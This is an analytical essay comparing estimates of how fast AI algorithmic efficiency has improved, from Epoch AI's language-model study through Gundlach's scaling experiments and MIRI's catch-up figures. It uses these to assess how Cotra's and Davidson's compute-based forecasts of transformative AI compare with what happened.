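*Algorithmic progress in language models* extended the work on images to text. Its researchers, from Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The models had scores on one of three standard collections of text: Penn Treebank, which is mostly news articles, and two sets of Wikipedia articles called WikiText. The scores measure how well a model predicts the next word, and the prediction error is called the loss.

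They began with a published scaling law, in which the loss L falls as a model gets more adjustable parameters (N) and more training text (D). They then let each parameter and each word of text count for more as methods improved:

L = A ÷ (N × 2^(t/T_N))^α + B ÷ (D × 2^(t/T_D))^β

Here t is the time since a base year. T_N is the time in which better methods achieve as much as doubling the parameters, and T_D is the same for training text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates of improvement add up:

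1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If each took 16 months to double, for example, effective compute would double every eight.

The researchers tried about 90 versions of this formula and tested how well each one predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their March 2024 preprint, the preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is the source of the often-quoted range of 5 to 14 months. For the conference version later that year, they corrected errors in the data and pooled results from different formulas because they were unsure which was right. The main estimate remained about eight months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Other researchers have since challenged this estimate.

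The appendix also reports a simpler check, similar to the original ImageNet method, which measures how much compute later models used to reach scores similar to those of two earlier language models. The compute needed halved every 12 months for one and every 17 months for the other. Images and language improved at about the same speed under either method. The fitted formulas give halving times of nine months for images and eight for language, while fixed targets give 16 months for images and 12 to 17 for language.

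The language estimate includes the switch to the Transformer, which the researchers estimate was equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute, or about 23% of all algorithmic gains over nine years. Cotra excluded breakthroughs from her halving times, and the Transformer could reasonably count as one. Leaving it out would lengthen the pooled estimate from 7.5 months to just under ten months, which is still far below two years.

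The estimate covers only a model's initial training on text, not later improvements such as prompting it to reason step by step. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total saving of about 22,000-fold, but no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold saving.

### The easy-gains hypothesis

There is also reason to expect faster progress on a new task, because researchers can make each discovery only once and tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A task that nobody has worked on should have more such gains left than ImageNet did in 2019.

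Tadepalli uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation. If A is the level of technology and R is research effort, then

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra effort helps. He applies the equation to AI as a whole, but it can also be applied to a single task, with A as the efficiency achieved so far. It then includes both sides of the disagreement, because a new task's low A makes progress faster, but its R may also be low, which slows progress down.

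If β were 0.25 and λ were 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, then after a 44-fold gain like the one on ImageNet, the same research effort would produce progress 2.6 times more slowly than at the start. Keeping the original pace would require about 6.6 times as much effort. An untried task with a seventh of ImageNet's later research effort would therefore improve at about the same rate as ImageNet. With less effort, it would improve more slowly, as Cotra assumed.

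### Comparing tasks by age

The table orders the tasks by how long researchers had worked on them when the measurement ended. For mixed-integer programming and chess, this is a rough count of years of research. For the other tasks, it runs from the first work on the benchmark or the year the benchmark appeared. The table omits Go and Dota 2 because their measurements cover a year or less.

| Task | Age (years) | Window | Halving time (months) | What was measured |
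|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming, later test | About 50 | 2001–2020 | 40 | Solving time |
| Mixed-integer programming, earlier test | About 45 | 21 years to about 2012 | 13 | Solving time |
| Chess | More than 40 | 1995–2015 | 42 | Compute used in play |
| Language | About 30 (Penn Treebank), 7 (WikiText) | 2012–2023 | 8 (2–22) | Training compute |
| ImageNet, fitted formula | 13 | 2012–2022 | 9 (4–25) | Training compute |
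| ImageNet, fixed target | 10 | 2012–2019 | 16 | Training compute |
| Atari games | 6 | 2015–2019 | 10–18 | Samples |
| Simulated robots, exact information | 5 | 2015–2020 | 5–24 | Samples |
| English–French translation | 3 | 2014–2017 | 6 | Training compute |
| Simulated robots, images only | 2 | 2018–2020 | 4–9 | Samples |

The rows for training compute, taken alone, show no clear trend with the age of the task. Across the whole table, the two slowest results belong to the oldest tasks and two of the fastest belong to the youngest, which fits the easy-gains hypothesis. But the measure also changes down the table, from solving time to training compute to samples, so age may not explain the pattern.

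The ages are also debatable. The ImageNet benchmark dates from 2009, but researchers were already training neural networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. If we count from then, image recognition is about as old as Penn Treebank.

Short measurement periods are a problem here, as they were for Go and Dota 2. The measurements for robots that see only images cover about two years and begin with a weak early system. Dorner points out that if the trend on one of these tasks continued, a robot would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. That is almost certainly impossible, so the rate will have to fall at some point.

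Following one task over time avoids some of these problems, but the results still conflict. Progress in linear programming was fast until 2004 and then nearly stopped, as the easy-gains hypothesis predicts. Language modeling shows no such slowdown. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020 and usually found slightly faster progress afterwards. But the data were too noisy to detect small changes, and growing investment could have hidden a decline in easy gains.

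Progress on Atari games suggests why a task's age is a poor guide to how fast it will improve. Sample efficiency barely improved in 2016, then rose quickly after researchers introduced a new family of methods in 2017. Dorner suggests that researchers may have used up most of the easy gains by 2015 and needed a breakthrough to find more. If so, the number of easy gains left depends more on how recently researchers found a new method than on how long they have studied the task.

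The table also has the selection problem that Grace described, because it includes only tasks that attracted enough successful work to produce a trend. Dorner chose popular tasks and acknowledged that popularity probably goes along with sustained progress. He also looked at benchmarks for physical robots, but one of them had only 31 citations, and only one of the citing publications reported a result on it. That is too little data to calculate a halving time, so the table is missing the neglected tasks that would best test Cotra's view.

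I think the table doesn't support lengthening a halving time just because a task is new, and only weakly supports shortening it. It also barely tests Cotra's argument that indirect progress is slower, because researchers were working directly on every task in the table.

The closest thing to a test of that argument is the difference between Dorner's two groups of simulated robots. In several recent papers on robots that see only images, researchers specifically tried to reduce the number of samples needed. Most other work in the field aimed at higher final scores, since simulated samples are easy to generate. Efficiency doubled every 5 months on average for the image-based robots and every 11 months for the robots with exact information. The rates differ by a factor of about two, which is within the range of 1.5 to 2.25 by which Cotra lengthened the ImageNet halving time. Dorner thought that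 the focus on sample efficiency might partly explain the faster rate, but the shorter window and weak starting point probably account for some of it too. He also found that researchers had cut the samples one Atari system needed more than tenfold just by retuning it to use fewer. Deliberate effort can therefore greatly reduce the samples needed in a short time, but retuning gives diminishing returns, so the reduction is weak evidence about the rate over decades.

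## 2024 to 2026: why estimates of algorithmic progress differ tenfold

By the end of 2025, estimates of algorithmic progress implied that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved in anywhere from two months to about two and a half years. Noisy data explain part of the spread, but researchers were also measuring different things and calling them all "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* had described this problem in 2024. Ho was also the first author of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated a halving time of about eight months.

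### What a single rate leaves out

An estimated rate of progress depends on how performance is measured. Language models' prediction error has fallen fairly steadily, but Ho points out that context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew slowly until about 2022. It rose sharply after researchers introduced FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer. The rate also depends on the level of performance chosen, as the ImageNet results showed. Fitting one formula to all levels requires a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

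Ho also separates two comparisons that people often confuse: how much less compute new algorithms need to match the old ones' performance, and how much more compute the old ones would need to match the new ones'. In Christiano's chess example, the new algorithms needed about 50 times less compute to match the old ones, but no finite amount of compute would let the old ones match the new. For machine learning, Ho knew of little reliable experimental evidence either way.

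### Gains that grow with scale

Some of that evidence came from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a November 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT. The team retrained old and new designs to find out which changes had produced the 22,000-fold saving implied by the eight-month halving time.

They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a finished design with an older version. Their test model was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, and they measured the compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. No single change saved as much as a factor of two:

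| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Moving the layers that keep signals at a steady scale | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a training procedure, instead of a simpler one | 1.67× |
| Newer method of encoding word order | 1.44× |
| Newer activation function | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains overstates the total. The product for all the changes since the LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer, is 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM at this scale, the saving was only 7.9-fold. Their analogy is a modern car with a Model T engine. It may run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the swap exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

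They then added published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each unit. The total was still about 76-fold, roughly 290 times too small.

To explain the gap, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Some prediction error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. For each design, the error above that floor followed

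excess error = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM that has to match a Transformer trained with C therefore needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, which means that every tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope.

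Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake in how to divide compute between model size and training text. Under Kaplan scaling, a rule published in 2020, a developer with ten times more compute would train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times more text. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases both by about 3.2 times. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the correction reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At 10^27 FLOP, their formula gives a reduction of several hundred-fold. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

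| Change, 2012 to 2023 | Saving at 2023 compute | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352× | Yes |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6× | No |
| Total (the rounded factors multiply to slightly more) | 3,360× | |

The total corresponds to a halving time of about 11 months. But for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the saving over the same period was perhaps 20-fold, a halving time of about 30 months. That is in the middle of Cotra's range and slower than Moore's law, which gives a 32-fold gain in ten years.

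The figure for 2023 is much less certain than the one for small runs, because it relies on extending the fitted curves almost five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, holding performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold (a halving time of 15 months) to 35,860-fold (9 months). They also found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The 22,000-fold saving they set out to explain is 6.5 times their central total. Better data and many small innovations they didn't test could account for the difference.

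For an LSTM and a modern Transformer, the answer to Ho's question changes about tenfold with the direction of the comparison. If each is trained with 10^22 FLOP, the rounded published curve fits imply that a Transformer could match that LSTM with about 340 times less compute, but an LSTM would need roughly 3,000 times more compute to match that Transformer.

### The starting point matters

If the efficiency gain from an algorithm grows with compute, increasing the compute budget can look like algorithmic progress. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and afterwards only trains larger versions of it. The developer's efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

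Cotra's forecast starts from the methods of 2020, so it needs a rate of progress that excludes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which language researchers had already made by then. That switch accounts for 72% of the total compute saving, measured in orders of magnitude. Excluding it leaves a saving of about 9.5-fold. If that accumulated over the six years from 2017 to 2023, the halving time was about 22 months, close to the two years that Cotra used for her most heavily weighted anchor.

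This calculation leaves out improvements in training data, so the true rate was probably higher. It also does not account for the possibility of another change as large as the Transformer.

Scale dependence also affects the ceiling. An improvement worth a factor of four in a large run today could be worth far more at the roughly 10^34 FLOP that her medium-horizon anchor requires. It could also look useless in a small experiment, so researchers may need large budgets to discover it.

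### Estimates from benchmark scores

Gundlach's experiments measured how well models predict text after their initial training. Since 2023, developers have also made large gains in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions or to reason step by step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) included these gains by measuring performance on 38 benchmarks.

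Different models have taken different tests, so the researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first put 179 models on a common scale. They assumed that

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and s is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. Two models can then be compared through a chain of shared benchmarks, even if they were never run on the same one.

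Next, they related each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the model's algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes trained by the same recipe. The algorithms don't change within a generation, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year, which is a halving time of 4.6 months.

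The result depends heavily on k, for which the data are thin. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold gain each year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. With a lower k, the formula attributes less of the improvement to extra compute and more to algorithms. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result less but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year, or from no algorithmic progress to a halving time of about two months. Their central estimate rises to nine times a year when they consider only the models with the best algorithms at each date.

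They also assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. The assumption is probably wrong, given Gundlach's evidence.

Later that December, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a simpler approach. It used an index that averages ten benchmarks and set a threshold every five points. At each threshold, it picked out the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The slope gives the rate of catch-up progress. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025.

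The slopes range from about a twofold fall in compute per year at one threshold to a 30,000-fold fall at another. The median is 16-fold, or a halving time of 2.9 months. The weighted average, which gives more weight to thresholds with better data, is 57-fold, or a halving time of two months. Most of the difference between the median and the weighted average comes from the 45-point threshold, where the data cover less than seven months and begin with Grok 3, a model that used a great deal of compute. Without that threshold, the weighted average is about 25-fold.

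Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result depended largely on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. He argued that both had reached their scores by using a lot of compute with relatively inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Rerunning the analysis without them still gave an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that claim. But he maintained that the method was unreliable and too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. He also agreed that threefold a year, the older estimate from language models, was too low for catch-up progress.

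MIRI's analysis gave an expected rate of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Shah's forecast for the same benchmark score implied about 13-fold. MIRI and Shah disagreed more about whether the index measures algorithmic progress than about what it would show.

### Why catch-up can be so fast

A developer trying to match an existing model can distill it, which means training a smaller model on the stronger one's outputs. These outputs can be much better training material than ordinary web text. Compute estimates for the smaller model usually leave out the compute used for the stronger one. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation.

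MIRI's analysis includes distilled models, on the grounds that existing models will help to train later ones. This is sensible for predicting how soon other developers will match a new system, but it is a mistake to apply the same rate to the first transformative model, which has no earlier transformative model to learn from. Developers could still use weaker models to write or filter training data, and they can train a model to give directly the answers it previously reached only after long reasoning. Some of the gain from distillation would therefore carry over, but nobody has measured how much.

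Catch-up rates also include training savings that make a model more expensive to use. MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3 came out 7.5 months later and did better on the tests with about a tenth of the training compute. But it reasons at length before answering and costs more to run, despite being smaller. A forecast of when somebody can afford to train a model would include this saving, even if the finished model were too expensive to use widely.

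Benchmarks also bias the estimates upward. Shah pointed out that developers increasingly train for the tests and test questions leak into training data over time. MIRI acknowledges that its index favours recent models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023.

The first model to reach a score may also have used more training compute than it needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the 45-point threshold about a week after Grok 3, with an estimated training compute far below Grok 3's. Algorithmic progress during that week does not explain an order-of-magnitude difference.

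### Separating learning algorithms from data

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, tries to sort the gains by type. One category is changes to the core learning algorithm, such as network design and training procedures. The others are methods for handling longer texts, engineering that makes better use of particular chips, better data, and changes that don't improve efficiency, such as teaching models to handle images.

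The post estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, changes to the core algorithm reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold from 2018 to early 2026. That is about 30% a year, or a halving time of 32 months, which is within Cotra's range. The post takes much of its evidence from the experiments on scale, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Its author has no experience training language models and presents the numbers as rough guesses.

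As a check, the post considers nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. The post suggests that this may break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. The halving time therefore varies widely depending on which of these gains count as algorithmic progress.

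| Savings included | Total | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600× | 9 |
| Everything except cheaper hardware | 100× | 13 |
| Learning algorithms and data | 40× | 16 |
| Learning algorithms only | 5× | 36 |

The third row is closest to what a compute forecast needs, because the forecast already counts cheaper hardware and fuller use of chips in its estimate of affordable compute.

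Forecasters can easily count engineering gains twice. Suppose that a company buys more chips and its use of them drops from 60% of their rated speed to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But a forecaster who assumes steady 60% use has already included that gain in the growth of compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. The post's author finds this implausible for Transformers, because seven years at that rate would mean a 16,000-fold gain. Some readers replied that Amodei's figure may describe only recent years.

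The contribution of better data is still unclear. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data quality. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which one curated dataset appeared to be ten times as efficient as earlier ones, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. If better data is the main source of progress, a fast rate on existing benchmarks is a poor guide to the rate on a new task, because someone first has to collect or generate suitable data for that task.

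### Averaging the estimates

Tadepalli combines four estimates into a single rate, measured as the yearly change in the natural logarithm of efficiency. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after subtracting hardware improvements. The other three estimates each get one sixth.

| Estimate | Weight | Rate (log points a year) | Halving time |
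|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models | 1/2 | 1.17 | 7 months |
| Training compute, language | 1/6 | 0.99 | 8.4 months |
| Training compute, images | 1/6 | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | Nearly 8 years |

The weighted average is 0.92, a halving time of nine months. Tadepalli's range of 0.42 to 2.02 corresponds to halving times from 20 months down to four. The rate in the last row comes from an earlier version of Gundlach's results. The total was higher in that version, but the part that doesn't depend on scale, 2.6-fold over eleven years, is the same in the current one.

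This is a useful summary of how much the evidence varies, but nine months isn't a good default for Cotra's model. Tadepalli gave prices half the weight because the aim was to estimate the efficiency of running AI systems, whereas Cotra needs the compute to train one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also argues that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. The last row covers a deliberately incomplete set of improvements, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the others, and averaging them doesn't cancel out measurement errors. The central benchmark estimate from Ho and colleagues, sixfold a year, is near the top of Tadepalli's range, and both of MIRI's figures are well above it.

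### Choosing a rate for a task nobody has done

Forecasting the first transformative model requires the rate of progress before any model has succeeded, and a catch-up series doesn't include that period. The forecast also requires the harder of Ho's two comparisons, because it depends on how much compute the methods of 2020 would need to reach a level that only later methods may reach in practice.

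None of the estimates measures this directly, but some come closer than others.

| Estimate | Halving time (months) | Use in forecasting the first transformative model |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | About 30 | Shows how slow progress can be at a fixed small scale; the target is far larger |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute | 11 | Includes the switch to Transformers, which came before 2020 |
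| The same, without that switch | 22 | Starts from roughly the right methods; leaves out data and post-training |
| Ho and colleagues | 4.6 | Follows models at the frontier; the range includes no progress at all |
| MIRI's analysis | 2 to 2.9 | Predicts how fast others will match a model; depends partly on that model existing |
| Tadepalli | 9 | Shows the spread of the evidence; averages different quantities |

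The estimate from Ho and colleagues is the closest in kind to what a forecast needs, because it concerns how much algorithmic improvements contributed as models reached new levels of capability. It is also among the least precise. The 22-month figure rests on controlled experiments, but it covers only text prediction and still depends on extrapolation. A forecaster could reasonably run the model with the first as a fast case and the second as a slow case, and give little weight to MIRI's rates. Both cases are faster than the two to three years in Cotra's main range, though 22 months is only slightly faster.

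A multiplier like the one in Epoch AI's interactive model can adjust a measured rate for a less familiar task. The forecaster first has to remove any gains from distillation or cheaper hardware from the measured rate, because the multiplier doesn't correct for them.

The evidence on scale is also a reason not to hold the halving time fixed when changing the spending forecast. If much of the measured progress appeared only because developers kept training larger models, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. A forecast that caps spending at 1% of GDP but leaves the halving time unchanged would then overestimate algorithmic progress after spending reaches the cap.

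## 2025 and 2026: the 2020 choice against what happened

By 2025, forecasters could compare five years of growth in AI training with the growth that compute models had assumed. John Crox did this for Davidson's takeoff model. In February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten did the same for Cotra's forecast and concluded that one bad input, the rate of algorithmic progress, had made her date about twenty years too late.

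Nobody has built a transformative model yet, so "too late" means later than other people's current forecasts, which Alexander places between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The growth rates are a firmer test because researchers have estimated them from existing models.

### Crox's re-run

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. With his original settings, the interactive version of the model projected that AI would automate the whole economy in about 2040.

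| Input | Davidson's setting | Crox's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 2.5× | 12× |
| Yearly gain from algorithms alone | 1.3× | 3× |
| Compute needed for full automation, with 2022 algorithms (FLOP) | 10^36 | 2 × 10^32 |

The growth rates come from Epoch AI, which estimated that physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox assumed that research effort grows 2.4-fold a year in order to reproduce Epoch AI's efficiency estimate (2.4^1.25 is about 3), though he also thought it plausible that spending on research would keep pace with spending on chips.

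For the lower requirement, he guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, based on test results and interviews with researchers. In Davidson's model, roughly six orders of magnitude separate automating 1% of tasks from automating all of them. Counting up from the 2024 systems, he got a requirement almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's.

The faster growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for a slowdown in spending and research, considered faster and slower scenarios, and arrived at an average of 2030.

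Astral Codex Ten reports that the model gives 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers, but this account omits the second change, which had the larger effect. The growth rates alone move the forecast only to 2034, and part of that shift comes from faster growth in physical compute.

### How much of the shortfall came from algorithms

According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms adding a threefold gain. He says Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in total, with a gain of only 30% a year from algorithms.

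The 3.6-fold total looks like a mistake, since it is also his figure for physical compute alone. Crox puts the original growth rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold, and Cotra's long-run rates work out to 2.3-fold. Using Crox's figure, algorithms account for a little under 60% of the shortfall, measured in doublings. They would account for about three-quarters if the two forecasters had expected 3.6-fold growth.

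Cotra's case is different because her forecast had spending rise much faster before 2025 than after it. Alexander told one reader that Cotra had predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly. If so, nearly all of her error in effective compute by that year came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her middle rate reduces the compute requirement fourfold in five years, compared with 243-fold at a rate of threefold a year.

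A halving time of 2.5 years is 0.4 halvings a year, compared with 0.75 for the 16-month ImageNet result and 1.58 for a threefold yearly gain. She therefore underestimated algorithmic progress by 1.18 halvings a year. About 30% of that shortfall (0.35) came from lengthening the ImageNet halving time, and about 70% (0.83) came from starting with ImageNet. For the anchors to which she gave a two-year halving time, the lengthening explains only 23%. If she had used the ImageNet rate unchanged, she would still have underestimated the five-year saving by a factor of 18.

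This split depends on the threefold figure, which researchers still dispute and which comes from language models, not from any transformative task. If progress is sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues' benchmark scores, the adjustment explains just 16% of the shortfall. But if the halving time is 22 months, as in Gundlach's results after removing the switch to Transformers, then ImageNet's rate was too fast and Cotra was right to slow it, although her middle value was slightly too slow.

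Starting from a different halving time would have helped her more than changing the adjustment. Hernandez and Brown's paper also reported the six-month halving time for translation. Multiplying that by the same factors of 1.5 to 2.25 gives 9 to 13.5 months, much closer to the 7.6 months that a threefold yearly gain implies. But the translation figure came from comparing only two systems over three years, so she had good reason to distrust it in 2020.

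### Whether hard tasks improve faster

Alexander attributes the low ImageNet figure to the task, matching AlexNet, being easy. He writes that later research found a tenfold difference in the apparent rate of progress between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, where much remains to be found. Advancing the frontier of AI is a hard task, so progress there was faster than Cotra's source suggested.

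Erdil and Besiroglu's results on images fit this description most closely, since their halving times shortened as the accuracy target rose. But even at roughly AlexNet's accuracy, their halving time was as short as the one Alexander gives for frontier AI, so an easy target can't be the main reason Hernandez and Brown got 16 months.

The method of measurement explains more of the difference. Cotra used a fixed-target result for images, while Alexander compares it with a result for language from a formula fitted to many models. That second method has given shorter halving times for both images and language.

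Gundlach's experiments provide better support for his conclusion. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and AlexNet's training run was tiny by current standards. If he is right, frontier progress is faster because frontier training runs use more compute, whether or not the task is harder.

One reader asked whether progress at the frontier would also slow once researchers had found the easy gains. Alexander wasn't sure. He thought that efforts to reduce the compute needed for a given level of intelligence should have diminishing returns, but that progress toward higher levels might not slow in the same way. Cotra's model estimates the compute needed for one fixed level, transformative AI, so diminishing returns would apply to it if researchers can reduce that compute before anyone reaches that level.

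### Why the halving time barely mattered in some re-runs

Alexander attributes the failure of Cotra's forecast to its rate of algorithmic progress, yet in the earlier re-runs with forecasters' inputs, changing the halving time barely affected the results. Both findings can be right, because the changes differed in size and the models differed in how much algorithmic improvement they allowed.

Hadshar lengthened a halving time from 1.6 years to 2.72, which lowers the rate of progress by about 0.26 halvings a year. Going from Cotra's middle value to threefold progress a year raises the rate by 1.18 halvings a year, a change more than four times as large.

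Cotra's ceilings matter even more, because at threefold a year, algorithmic progress on the medium-horizon anchor reaches its ceiling in 2026. The next table gives that anchor's median crossing date under different growth rates. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping all the other anchors barely changes her estimates, so this one is a fair test. The calculation starts from her $1 billion training run in 2025 at the 2022 price of computation, keeps her spending limit of 1% of the largest economy's output, and attributes any growth in physical compute beyond her price trend to higher spending.

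| Growth from 2025 | With Cotra's ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2041 | 2041 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year from 2020 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6× a year until the spending limit | 2038 | 2038 |
| Both | 2036 | 2029 |

With the ceiling in place, tripling efficiency every year does not by itself change the forecast date. If the ceiling is removed, the same change brings the date forward by ten years, more than the faster growth in physical compute does. Alexander's claim that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations is therefore true only if the ceiling is also removed.

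Davidson's model allows much more algorithmic progress than Cotra's. In Crox's central run, algorithms improve by six or seven orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, more than Cotra's highest ceiling allowed by 2100. Much of that gain comes from AI systems doing the research, which Cotra's model leaves out. Crox's re-run therefore shows the effect of a faster rate in Davidson's model, and the result doesn't carry over to Cotra's spreadsheet.

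The ceilings also weaken another of Alexander's suggestions. Following Hobbhahn, he suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have revealed how important the halving time was if Cotra had entered it as a range. But varying the halving time while keeping the ceilings fixed would have made it look unimportant to the median date. She would have had to vary both together to find the problem.

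### Were the inputs fitted to a respectable date?

A commenter under Alexander's post suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast date in advance. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she would have changed some other input and ended up with a similar date. The commenter attributed this to the motivated reasoning that most people fall into, not to deceit. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it mainly to thinking and conversation rather than to events.

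Alexander replied that looking into the history had made him doubt this. He said that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little room to choose another number, and even rounding it toward faster progress would have left her date far too late. The commenter answered that her revision listed about five reasons for shorter timelines, none of which was simply a faster algorithmic rate, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in other ways.

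Alexander is right that a modest change in the rate wouldn't have fixed the forecast, but Cotra had more choice than he suggests, because her sources contained both faster and slower rates. Neither side has direct evidence of her motives. If a preference for a respectable date did influence her inputs, it more likely affected the weights on the anchors than the halving time.

Kokotajlo got an early date from the same spreadsheet. He recalls changing each of Cotra's inputs at the time to a value he thought more accurate, which gave a median of around 2030. When another reader suggested that he had chosen inputs to match an intuition, he said he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure. Because he changed several inputs at once, his result doesn't show how much the halving time contributed. According to one critic of the report, Kokotajlo's main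 improvement was substituting his own estimate of the compute required, which would fit Crox's finding that the requirement matters more than the growth rates.

### The year from which progress starts

David Schneider-Joseph, another commenter, raised a problem with the requirement itself, and Alexander thought it important enough to repeat in *Open Thread 422*, a later post on his blog. Her estimate that 2020 machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain came from comparing human designs with natural ones. Most of her reference points, such as dialysis machines and solar panels, have little to do with the state of algorithms in 2020. Schneider-Joseph argued that the same comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

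If he is right, the halving time starts from an arbitrary year. Twenty years of progress amount to 2.4 orders of magnitude at a halving time of 2.5 years, almost the whole gap that Cotra estimated, and to 9.5 at threefold a year. So a forecaster who adopts the faster rate without a better estimate of the starting level makes this problem worse. Crox partly avoids it because he starts from what the systems of 2024 could do and how much effective compute they used. His starting point is dated, but it depends on his guess about how much research those systems could automate.

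### Whether language models removed the proxy problem

Cotra's case for a slower rate assumed that researchers would be working on something other than a transformative model. Since 2020, the largest AI companies have put most of their effort into general models that begin as language models, which have become the main route to broad capability. Halving the compute needed to train one of these models now nearly halves the compute needed to train a transformative model.

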